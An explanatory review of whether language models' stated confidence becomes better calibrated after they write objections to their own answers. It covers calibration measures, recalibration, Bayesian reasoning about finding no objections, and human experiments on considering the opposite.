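# Whether language models' stated confidence tracks correctness after they argue against their own answers

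## The question and how calibration is measured

A user can ask a large language model for an answer and then for the probability that the answer is right. Companies that build on these models want to act on answers with high probabilities and send the rest to a person for checking. That works only if the stated probabilities track correctness, and they are often too high. Psychologists have long advised overconfident people to think of reasons why they may be wrong, and this advice is easy to turn into prompts. The model answers and states its confidence, writes objections to its answer, and then states its confidence again.

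*ConfidenceBench* by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), a test of stated confidence, includes a problem in which the model has to find the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round the result. √867 is 29.44486, so the digit is 4 and the answer is 85. Suppose a model rounds the root to 29.445, takes the digit 5, and answers 107 with 90% confidence. When asked for objections, it writes that the digit may come from a rounded root and that its value for √456 may be off, then lowers its confidence to 60%. Lower confidence is more appropriate for a wrong answer, but a model that had correctly answered 85 could write the same objections and also drop to 60%. The revised confidence would then not distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one.

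We need to distinguish three questions: whether confidence changes at all, whether it falls more on wrong answers than on right ones, and whether it rises when the model looks for objections and finds few. An equal fall on right and wrong answers is a uniform shift, while a larger fall on wrong answers is a differential shift. Only a differential shift can show that the objections carry information. For the same reason, a rise in confidence after finding few objections is justified only if answers that attract few objections are right more often.

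### Ways of getting a confidence out of a model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it to write a number from 0 to 100 beside its answer. Most of the studies in later sections use this stated confidence because it works with closed models that return only text.

Another method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model gives to the reply "True" as its confidence. Where the provider hides these probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking many times and counting how often the model replies "True". Researchers can also measure confidence without any self-assessment by asking the original question several times and taking the share of answers that match. Some prompts ask for probabilities on several rival answers, which are then scaled to add up to one. A later section covers this method.

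These methods give different numbers for the same answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared them on trivia questions, using the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. Expected calibration error, defined below, was 0.068 for the stated number, 0.140 for agreement and 0.164 for "True". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5. When agreement over three repeats was used instead of stated confidence, the chance was 0.765 and 0.790. Agreement did worse because a model that holds a false belief tends to repeat it, and four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers came back in all three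 repeats. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the exact figures mean little.

Meyer and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in different words. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 80%, even though nobody had raised an objection. A study that measures confidence before and after objections therefore needs a comparison group in which the model is only asked again. Otherwise, changes that any second prompt would cause will be attributed to the objections.

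A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that weaker models, which got 16% to 29% right on a hard ten-choice exam, stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they gave to the answer tokens. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found stated confidence and token probabilities much closer together for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They also note that once a model's written reasoning has named an answer, the probability of the model then choosing that answer reflects the text it has just produced. Written objections to an answer presumably distort the internal probability too.

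### Four measures and ten answers

Let pᵢ be the confidence on answer i, from 0 to 1. Let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let N be the number of answers. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy:

Overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

A negative value means underconfidence. Opposite errors cancel, so a model that is far too sure on hard questions and far too modest on easy ones can come out at zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this problem by sorting answers into bins by their confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each bin k, which holds nₖ answers:

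ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |confₖ − accₖ|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A model gets its best average Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the true probability that its answer is correct. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time averages 0.1875, which is a useful baseline.

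AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking alone. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(the right answer has the higher confidence) + ½ · P(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how a signal ranks the answers, so it can compare signals on different scales. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for that reason to compare stated confidence with agreement among samples. ECE and overconfidence measure calibration, AUROC measures discrimination, and the Brier score combines the two.

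For example, a model might give ten answers, six of them right, each with a stated confidence of 0.9. All ten fall in one bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.3, so ECE is 0.30. The Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. All the confidences tie, so AUROC is 0.5. The table shows two possible outcomes after the model writes objections to its answers.

| | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
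|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before objections: all at 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Uniform shift: all move to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Differential shift: right answers stay at 0.9, wrong ones move to 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.042 | 1 |

After the differential shift, a reader can use stated confidence to identify every wrong answer, yet ECE is 0.18. Confidence is 0.9 instead of 1 on the 60% of answers that are right, and 0.3 instead of 0 on the 40% that are wrong (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18). After the uniform shift, ECE is 0, even though confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are wrong.

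The Brier score puts the two cases in the right order, but it also improves under the uniform shift, from 0.33 to 0.24, and a reader could mistake that for insight. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, use a standard way of splitting the score to keep these apart:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). The uniform shift lowers reliability from 0.09 to 0 and leaves resolution at 0. The differential shift raises resolution from 0 to 0.24.

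Real data can show the same pattern as the toy example. Alves and Vermeersch graded 10,705 answers, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions, from a small 2024 model with two billion parameters. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07. A classifier they trained on the model's internal activity had a worse ECE, 0.22, but better resolution, 0.064 compared with 0.012. A cut-off of 0.5 on stated confidence kept almost all the answers, and 82% of those were right, compared with 80% of all answers. The same cut-off on the classifier's scores kept about three quarters of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it kept were right.

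### Recalibration, the cheap rival

If a round of objections only brings every confidence down by the same amount, there is a cheaper way to get the same result. Recalibration takes answers whose correctness is known and fits a formula that corrects the confidence numbers afterwards. A common choice is Platt scaling:

c′ = σ(a · logit(c) + b), where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

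Here c is the original confidence, c′ is the corrected confidence, and a and b are fitted parameters. In the ten-answer example, a = 1 and b = −1.79 turn 0.9 into 0.6. This exactly reproduces the uniform shift and its ECE of 0 without the model writing any objections.

What the formula cannot do is reorder answers. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, gives the short proof. If a correction is strictly increasing, as Platt scaling is whenever a is positive, then any cut-off on the new scale selects the same answers as some cut-off on the old one, so AUROC stays where it was. Shen tested eleven small open models, and Gemma 3 1B is the clearest case. On school science questions it was right 25.5% of the time with an ECE of 0.687. Platt scaling brought ECE down to 0.030. AUROC was 0.516, so the confidence was almost perfectly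 calibrated and about as good as a coin toss at finding errors. (Temperature scaling, a simpler formula that only divides the logit by a constant, got no further than 0.262, since it can never move a confidence from above one half to below it.)

The fair test of self-criticism is therefore to recalibrate the confidences from before and after the objections separately, then compare the two sets on fresh questions. In the example, the confidences from before the objections have a Brier score of 0.24 after recalibration. The score for those from the differential shift can get arbitrarily close to 0, because a formula can push 0.9 towards 1 and 0.3 towards 0.

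Comparing how much confidence right and wrong answers lose can be misleading. Suppose right answers start at 0.95, wrong answers start at 0.80, and objections only subtract 1.5 from every logit. Right answers then fall 14 points, to 0.81, and wrong answers fall 33 points, to 0.47. Wrong answers lose more than twice as much, but the order of the answers has not changed, and Platt scaling would have done as well. A larger fall on wrong answers shows that the objections added information only if it exceeds what such a formula would produce. The clearest sign of that is a higher AUROC.

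Recalibration requires graded answers. Shen used 200 per task. *Pinocchio* (2026), which concerns fast uncertainty estimates for closed models, reports an ECE of 0.271 before Platt scaling and 0.050 after fitting it on about 100 graded answers. But the right correction depends on the task, so it cannot be fitted for a new kind of question without an answer key. In that case, even a uniform reduction in confidence might help, provided the model was overconfident to begin with and the reduction is not too large. This would roughly correct a known bias, but it would not show that the model had found its mistakes.

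### Where ECE goes wrong

ECE depends partly on how the answers are grouped into bins. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) computed it for GPT-5.2 on one set of exam questions and got 0.082 with ten bins and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins that each held about the same number of answers, ECE was 0.051. The answers and confidences were the same in all three calculations. An improvement of 0.02 or 0.03 after a round of objections is no larger than these differences.

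Small samples inflate measured calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.6 confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 0.6 by an average of 0.12 through luck alone. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each and increases this noise, but using too few can hide real gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins with the least bias grows with sample size, so no single number suits every study.

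Models also use very little of the confidence scale. Across the six main models that Dai and Wang tested, the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of all stated confidences. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. When nearly all stated confidences are 90, 95 or 100, most bins are empty and ECE measures little more than overconfidence. AUROC is less affected, though every tie counts as half a point and pulls it towards 0.5. Bunching especially affects before-and-after comparisons, because a model that mostly states round numbers may not report small changes, and instead stays at 95 or drops to 90.

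All of these measures depend on accurate grading, because a correct answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that automatic matching had marked correct answers wrong, for example because a first name was missing. Correcting the grades raised DeepSeek's accuracy by four points.

### Stated confidence in 2026, before any objections

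Michael and colleagues measured how far models' stated confidence is from their accuracy when nobody asks them to argue against their own answers. Theirs is the most careful general estimate because they preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses in advance. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

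Results varied widely around that nine-point average. Models were overconfident on logic questions from the American law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, and nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and school reading comprehension. Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which only difficulty varies. The model guesses the age at which a person will die, given their sex and an age they have already reached, and states the probability that the guess falls within a certain number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, models stated 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For twenty years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true probability did. Models marketed as reasoning models did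 much better on this test, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated and true probability, against 0.48 for the rest.

Because of this hard–easy effect, long known in people, self-criticism can appear to improve or worsen calibration depending on which questions a researcher chooses. If a round of objections lowered confidence by ten points on every question, calibration would improve on the law school questions and worsen on the science trivia.

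Lowering stated confidence would worsen some models' calibration on almost any kind of question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories. It tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for the lowest Brier score (lower is better), 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing and honestly reporting the odds of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent release, scored worst at 0.367.

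Some newer models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked flagship models from six companies 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more on all 123 answers, averaging 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 90 or more on 97 answers, averaging 94.5, and 94.8% of those were right. It rated another 20 answers in the eighties, and 65% of those were right. This is a small company study by a single author, and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers over format, so the true gap for GPT-5.6-sol is probably smaller. The grader does not affect how closely the stated confidences cluster, and that clustering leaves very little variation for recalibration to use.

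Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, comes nearer to a before-and-after design. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their chances before attempting a problem and rated their answer after writing it, with no request for objections in between. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE improved greatly, from 0.483 to 0.286, but its ranking of right answers above wrong ones hardly changed. Its AUROC went from 0.679 to 0.690, well within the margin of error. On mathematics, Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.791, so seeing its answer did help it tell right answers from wrong ones. On the logic puzzles, however, it got worse on both measures, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695. Kale capped outputs at 450 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. Even so, the results give reason not to assume that a second look improves confidence ratings.

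The widest gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Part of the gap is a selection effect, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest will pick many that it has overrated. But AUROC was 0.714, so the conjectures it resolved tended to be ones it had rated higher, which helps in deciding where to spend computing time. A formula applied to the stated probabilities could correct most of the 51-point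 gap, so self-criticism would be worth doing only if it raised AUROC.

Michael and colleagues suggest that prompting models for more reflection and self-criticism could reduce overconfidence. They base this on what works in people and on how well the reasoning models did, but they did not test it.

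## What finding few objections should imply, in theory

Suppose a model answers a question, looks for reasons the answer may be wrong, and finds none. Whether its confidence should rise depends on how often the same search would find nothing if the answer were wrong. Probability theory gives an exact condition for when it should, and philosophers debating when a lack of evidence can support a conclusion have reached nearly the same one.

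### The condition from Bayes' rule

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states a confidence of 0.7 on each. It then searches every answer for an objection. The search has a 0.8 chance of finding nothing against a right answer and a 0.2 chance of finding nothing against a wrong one. It therefore finds nothing against 56 of the 70 right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Of those 62 answers, 56 are right, so the model's confidence in each of them should rise to 56/62, or about 0.90.

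Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, covers the general case. Let p be the confidence before the search, a the chance of finding nothing if the answer is right, and b the chance of finding nothing if it is wrong:

P(right | nothing found) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

For any p between 0 and 1, this probability is greater than p only if a is greater than b. In other words, a search must be more likely to find no objections when the answer is right than when it is wrong. The table keeps p at 0.7 and a at 0.8 and changes only b.

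| Chance of finding nothing if wrong (b) | Confidence after finding nothing | Confidence after finding an objection | AUROC after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

Right answers attract objections equally rarely in all three rows, so that fact alone can't tell us what finding few objections implies. The AUROC column also shows this. Every answer starts at 0.7 confidence, so AUROC starts at 0.5, and after the search it is (1 + a − b)/2. When a and b are equal, AUROC stays at 0.5 and the search cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

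When b is 0.6, an objection lowers confidence by 16 points, but finding nothing raises it by only 6. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) uses drug tests to show when this happens. If a drug is equally likely to be toxic or safe and the test beats chance overall, a toxic result is stronger evidence than a clean one whenever the test is better at recognizing safe drugs than toxic ones. In the extreme case of a cautious critic that never objects to a right answer but catches only a tenth of the wrong ones, a single objection proves the answer wrong, while finding none raises confidence only from 0.7 to 0.72.

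### Expected confidence stays the same

With b at 0.2, the model has a 62% chance of ending at 0.90 and a 38% chance of ending at 0.37. Weighted by those chances, the two outcomes average exactly 0.7, the confidence it started with. This holds for any values of p, a and b, because the two terms just split the right answers into those that drew an objection and those that did not:

P(nothing found) · P(right | nothing found) + P(objection) · P(right | objection) = P(right)

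According to LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, a high chance of weak evidence one way has to balance a low chance of strong evidence the other way. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to tossing a coin. After five heads in a row, an analyst is 84% sure that the chance of heads is not fixed at one half. Another head, which has a probability of 0.80, would raise this to 90%, and a tail would lower it to 60%, so the average weighted by probability is still 84%.

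So a model cannot gain confidence from finding nothing unless it would have lost confidence by finding something. Nor should its confidence fall predictably. If it goes from 0.9 to 0.6 on every answer whenever someone asks for objections, then either 0.9 was too high or 0.6 is too low. The rule doesn't settle which, but if 0.9 was too high, the model could have lowered it before the search. The same applies to averages over many questions. If a model's confidences are calibrated both before and after the objections, both averages equal its accuracy and therefore each other. (The Martingale Score, which a later section covers, tests models for predictable changes of this kind.)

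Metodiev and colleagues conclude that merely contemplating possible outcomes should not change a rational belief. But they assume an analyst who has fully specified every hypothesis and knows what each implies. Language models, like people, have not worked out everything that follows from what they know, so self-criticism can still be useful even though writing objections gives a model no new data. The model in the earlier example rounded √867 to 29.445 and read off the digit 5. If it squares 29.445, it gets 867.008, which is more than 867, so the calculation shows, without any outside information, that the true root is smaller and the digit cannot be 5.

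### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, but Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, held that it is sometimes a respectable way to reason. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, quotes a later version of Walton's scheme: if a claim were true, it would be known to be true; it is not known to be true; therefore it is not true. Applied to the claim "this answer is wrong", the argument is that the model would have found an objection if the answer were wrong, and it found none, so the answer is right. The strength of this argument depends mostly on whether the model would in fact have found an objection to a wrong answer.

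In Bayesian terms, the premise sets b to zero. No real search is that good, and Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, replaces the premise with a weaker condition, that the evidence is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. A lack of bear tracks is evidence that no bear has visited, but only for someone who looked, since a person who stays indoors sees no tracks either way. It is also not evidence if a friend covers up any tracks that appear. Language models can fail in both ways. A model may write that it sees no problems without checking anything, or it may explain away each doubt as it comes up. In either case, wrong answers will pass as easily as right ones.

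Eva and Hartmann point out that standard Bayesian theory has no canonical way of updating on the mere absence of evidence. This matters more when a person simply notices that no objection comes to mind than when someone has run a definite search, because finding nothing in a search is an event with its own probabilities.

The argument's strength also depends on how complete the search was. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic, where the fact that a colleague "hasn't said that he's not coming" is weak evidence that he will come if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but strong evidence if everyone has. They asked 72 students to rate arguments of this form from 0 to 10. The average was 3.36, but it rose to 6.16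 when the argument was that a book must be on the shelf because the library catalogue did not list it as missing. The students were evidently judging the completeness of the record as well as the form of the argument. A model's list of objections is closer to the picnic before everyone has replied, since nothing guarantees that the list covers the ways an answer could be wrong.

One of Walton's examples is that you should treat a gun as loaded if you do not know that it is unloaded. Hinton objects that this is advice about how to act, not a reason to believe that the gun is loaded. The same distinction applies to confidence. A company may sensibly have a person check every answer that attracts an objection, even if most of those answers are right. But lowering a model's stated confidence as a precaution makes that number less accurate.

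Using an empty search well therefore requires knowing how good the searcher is. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) describes a shopper who smells no durian, a very pungent fruit, and concludes that the shop has none. Wondering whether their nose is working, the shopper sniffs a mandarin. Smelling it justifies more confidence that there is no durian, even though it provides no information about the shop's stock. The equivalent for a language model is to run the search on answers already known to be wrong and count how often it finds nothing, which estimates b. Doing the same with answers known to be right estimates a. Like recalibration, this test requires an answer key. A model that has never had such a test has little basis for deciding how much its own empty search should count.

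### Shared blind spots

A general reason to expect b to be high when a model criticises itself is that the same parameters produce both the answer and the critique. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) make this point in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a theoretical paper without new experiments. People's monitoring of their own thinking is at least partly separate from the thinking itself, whereas a language model's critique starts from the same false beliefs as its answer. An early error can therefore go unnoticed, and further rounds of reflection may even strengthen the model's confidence in it.

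The size of the problem depends on what kinds of error the model makes. Suppose that 20 of the 30 wrong answers come from false beliefs and 10 from slips, such as a dropped minus sign. The search finds nothing against a false belief 80% of the time, the same rate as for a right answer, because the model takes both to be true. It finds nothing against a slip 20% of the time. The search therefore finds nothing against 18 of the 30 wrong answers (16 false beliefs and 2 slips), so b is 0.6 and confidence should rise only to 0.76.

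Searching again for objections barely helps. Even if repeated searches removed every slip, the answers that passed would still include 20 false beliefs for every 70 right answers, so confidence should never go above 70/90, or about 0.78. A model that treated each empty search as independent evidence would reach 0.91 after five of them. Meyer and colleagues found that a model with a false belief tends to give the same wrong answer on every repeat, which suggests that errors of this kind are common, at least on trivia.

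However, checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding the third decimal of √867 takes several steps, any of which can go wrong, while squaring 29.445 takes one multiplication. The model uses the same parameters for both, but the calculation is different, so it won't necessarily repeat the mistake. There is also some direct evidence that checking and producing draw on different information. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, propose ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and then judge each answer separately. The answer it was most likely to produce and the answer it rated most likely to be correct agreed on only 592 questions.

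This shows that a model's check can disagree with its answer, which the strongest form of the blind-spot argument rules out. It doesn't show that the check is right when the two disagree, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin note that earlier studies conflict on whether models are better at judging answers or producing them. They also find signs that models are more likely to accept a claim they are given when they have little knowledge of the subject. That would raise b on the questions where wrong answers are most likely.

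The reply is therefore strongest where a check has its own procedure, as in arithmetic. It is weak for a question such as a person's year of birth, where a model without a search engine can only draw on the same memory again. Han and colleagues make the testable prediction that, without outside verification, self-correction should help more on tasks where the model's self-assessments separate its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Where separation is poor, self-correction may turn right answers into wrong ones.

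### Why the number of objections is a poor measure

In the cases so far, a search either found an objection or found nothing, but actual prompts often ask for a list. A short list isn't necessarily a sign that the answer is right. If a prompt asks for five objections and the model always writes five, the chance of getting five is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the count carries no information, as in the bottom row of the table.

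Leaving the number open helps only a little. The length of the list will still depend on how long the model's replies usually are and on the subject, since there is more to say against any answer about the causes of a war than against a sum. Many objections also fit almost any answer, such as that the question may be ambiguous or that the sources may be out of date. (In people, the effort of thinking up reasons matters as well as the reasons themselves, as the next section describes.)

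What an objection should do to confidence depends on how much likelier it is to come up against a wrong answer than a right one. If the objections are independent of each other, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the answer is right by a separate ratio for each:

odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × …, where rᵢ = P(objection i | right) / P(objection i | wrong)

A confidence of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. Ten generic objections, each as likely to arise against a right answer as a wrong one, leave confidence at 0.7. One objection that is twenty times more likely to arise against a wrong answer, such as a failed multiplication, lowers it to about 0.10. Counting objections would make the answer with ten look far worse, even though it is more likely to be right.

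The objections usually aren't independent either, because a model asked for more often rewords the ones it has. To handle a similar problem with rival answers, Wang and Stengel-Eskin weight each rival by the model's confidence in it and discount rivals that repeat one another or do not contradict the original answer. Objections would need similar treatment before their total could be very informative.

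## What experiments with people found

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the best-known test of whether people judge their answers better after listing objections. In it, 68 paid volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, each volunteer chose an option and stated a probability between 0.5 and 1 that it was right. For ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against both options and rated the strength of each reason before choosing.

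### Which reasons helped

Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. Nearly two thirds of that drop came from better answers, since accuracy rose by 4.0 points and average confidence fell by 2.3. Taken by itself, the rise in accuracy could be chance. People wrote their reasons before choosing an answer, so they could still change their minds. A model that only revises its confidence in an answer it has already given cannot improve its accuracy this way.

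In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. They stated their confidence last. The table compares each group's answers with and without written reasons. Reliability is the calibration part of the Brier score, and lower is better.

| What people wrote | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Reliability |
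|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons had no effect, presumably because people had already thought of them. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration, but confidence fell by less than a point, and the drop in overconfidence was not statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contradicting reasons help, a slightly stronger claim than their figures support. The group that wrote one reason of each kind improved its reliability by 0.006, the same amount as the group that wrote only a contradicting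 reason. Its improvement was not statistically significant, but the experiment does not show that one instruction worked better than the other.

People also found it hard to write objections. Of the 66 volunteers asked for a contradicting reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones, and the main analysis excluded those 11. Volunteers who wrote both a supporting and a contradicting reason often wrote an objection that only qualified the supporting reason.

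Resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In the first experiment the technique doubled it from 0.009 to 0.018, but that too could be chance. The reasons people wrote suggest something closer to a uniform shift in confidence. Koriat and colleagues let people write as many or as few reasons as they liked, and found that those who wrote few objections to an answer were no more confident in it. Confidence had a correlation of 0.28 with the number of reasons for the chosen answer and −0.07 with the number against it. For the strength of the first reason given, the correlations were 0.66 and −0.02.

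To explain this, Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections makes people less confident in general, but that people still base their confidence in a particular answer on what supports it. They did not report whether answers with fewer objections were right more often.

Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein observe in *Categorical Confidence* that the few techniques that reduce overconfidence tend to be directive. People may learn from them which way to adjust their stated confidence without getting a better sense of what they know. For example, someone asked to explain why they might be wrong can easily guess that the experimenter thinks they are too sure.

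*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) provides some evidence that considering the opposite doesn't reduce bias merely because people guess what the experimenter wants. In two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality, the researchers compared people induced to consider the opposite with people told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The instruction to be fair makes the experimenter's wishes more obvious, yet it corrected bias less. Similarly, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a number they had been given were less influenced by it in their own estimates. Neither study measured how well confidence matches correctness.

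### A weaker effect in later tests

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, measured this effect and found it much smaller than the 1980 study did. They compared two instructions: to give reasons that a rejected option might be right, and to name missing information that would help settle the question, such as whether a certain car is a saloon or an SUV.

With 254 students and four-option questions, arguing for a rejected option left confidence where it was, at 61.4% compared with 61.1% for students who wrote nothing. Accuracy was higher, at 44.2% compared with 37.6%. A second test used 250 people and two-option questions drawn at random from a large database. There the same instruction lowered confidence by two points and did nothing for accuracy, and overconfidence went from 4.5 to 3.4 points, a change well within chance. (Walters and colleagues also give accuracy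 in the 1980 study as 69.7% after people listed reasons. That figure is the average confidence, and accuracy was 66.9%.)

Listing unknowns did better than arguing for a rejected option, though the advantage was not statistically significant. In the second test, it lowered overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. On topics where people were normally overconfident, such as calories and atomic weights, overconfidence fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. It hardly changed on the other topics, but this difference between topics narrowly missed statistical significance. The result also doesn't show that people got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because someone who became less confident about every calorie question could produce the same pattern.

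### When ten objections persuade less than two

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, varied how many objections people wrote, which the experiments above were not designed to do. They were studying hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that its outcome was always likely. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

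In the first experiment, with 56 students, some were asked to list either two or ten ways for the losing side to win, and then rated its chance of victory. Those asked for ten put the chance at 24%, lower than the 45% given by those asked for two. A control group that did not know the outcome put the chance of a given side winning at 55%.

In the second experiment, 79 students answered the reverse question, how likely the actual outcome would have seemed beforehand. This experiment also included a new group that knew the outcome but listed nothing.

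| Group | Rated chance of the actual outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew it, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

Asking students to list ten alternatives to the actual outcome increased hindsight bias by ten points compared with listing none. Asking for two reduced it by four points, but that difference was not significant, so the experiment shows more clearly that listing many alternatives hurts than that listing a few helps. Sanna and colleagues also report that students who listed more alternatives rated the actual outcome as more likely, with a correlation of 0.51. That correlation pools the students asked for two with those asked for ten, so it mostly reflects the difference between the two groups.

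Their explanation is the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people who find it hard to think of examples take the difficulty as evidence that few exist. A student who struggles to find a seventh way for the Gurkhas to win concludes that there cannot be many. On a seven-point scale, the median difficulty rating was 6 for listing ten alternatives and 3 for listing two.

The students' difficulty in finding ten alternatives was weak evidence about the war, because ten are hard to find for almost any event. Most of the difficulty came from the number the experimenter chose, but the students attributed it to the war itself.

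Two follow-up studies tried to separate the effect of finding it hard to think of alternatives from the effect of the alternatives themselves. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz (2003) asked people for 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Asking for 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. For them the trend was reversed, as would be expected if they stopped treating the difficulty as information and relied on the arguments instead. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, Sanna, Schwarz and Small (2002) had people contract their brow muscles, as they would when concentrating hard, while thinking about alternatives. This also made the known outcome seem more likely.

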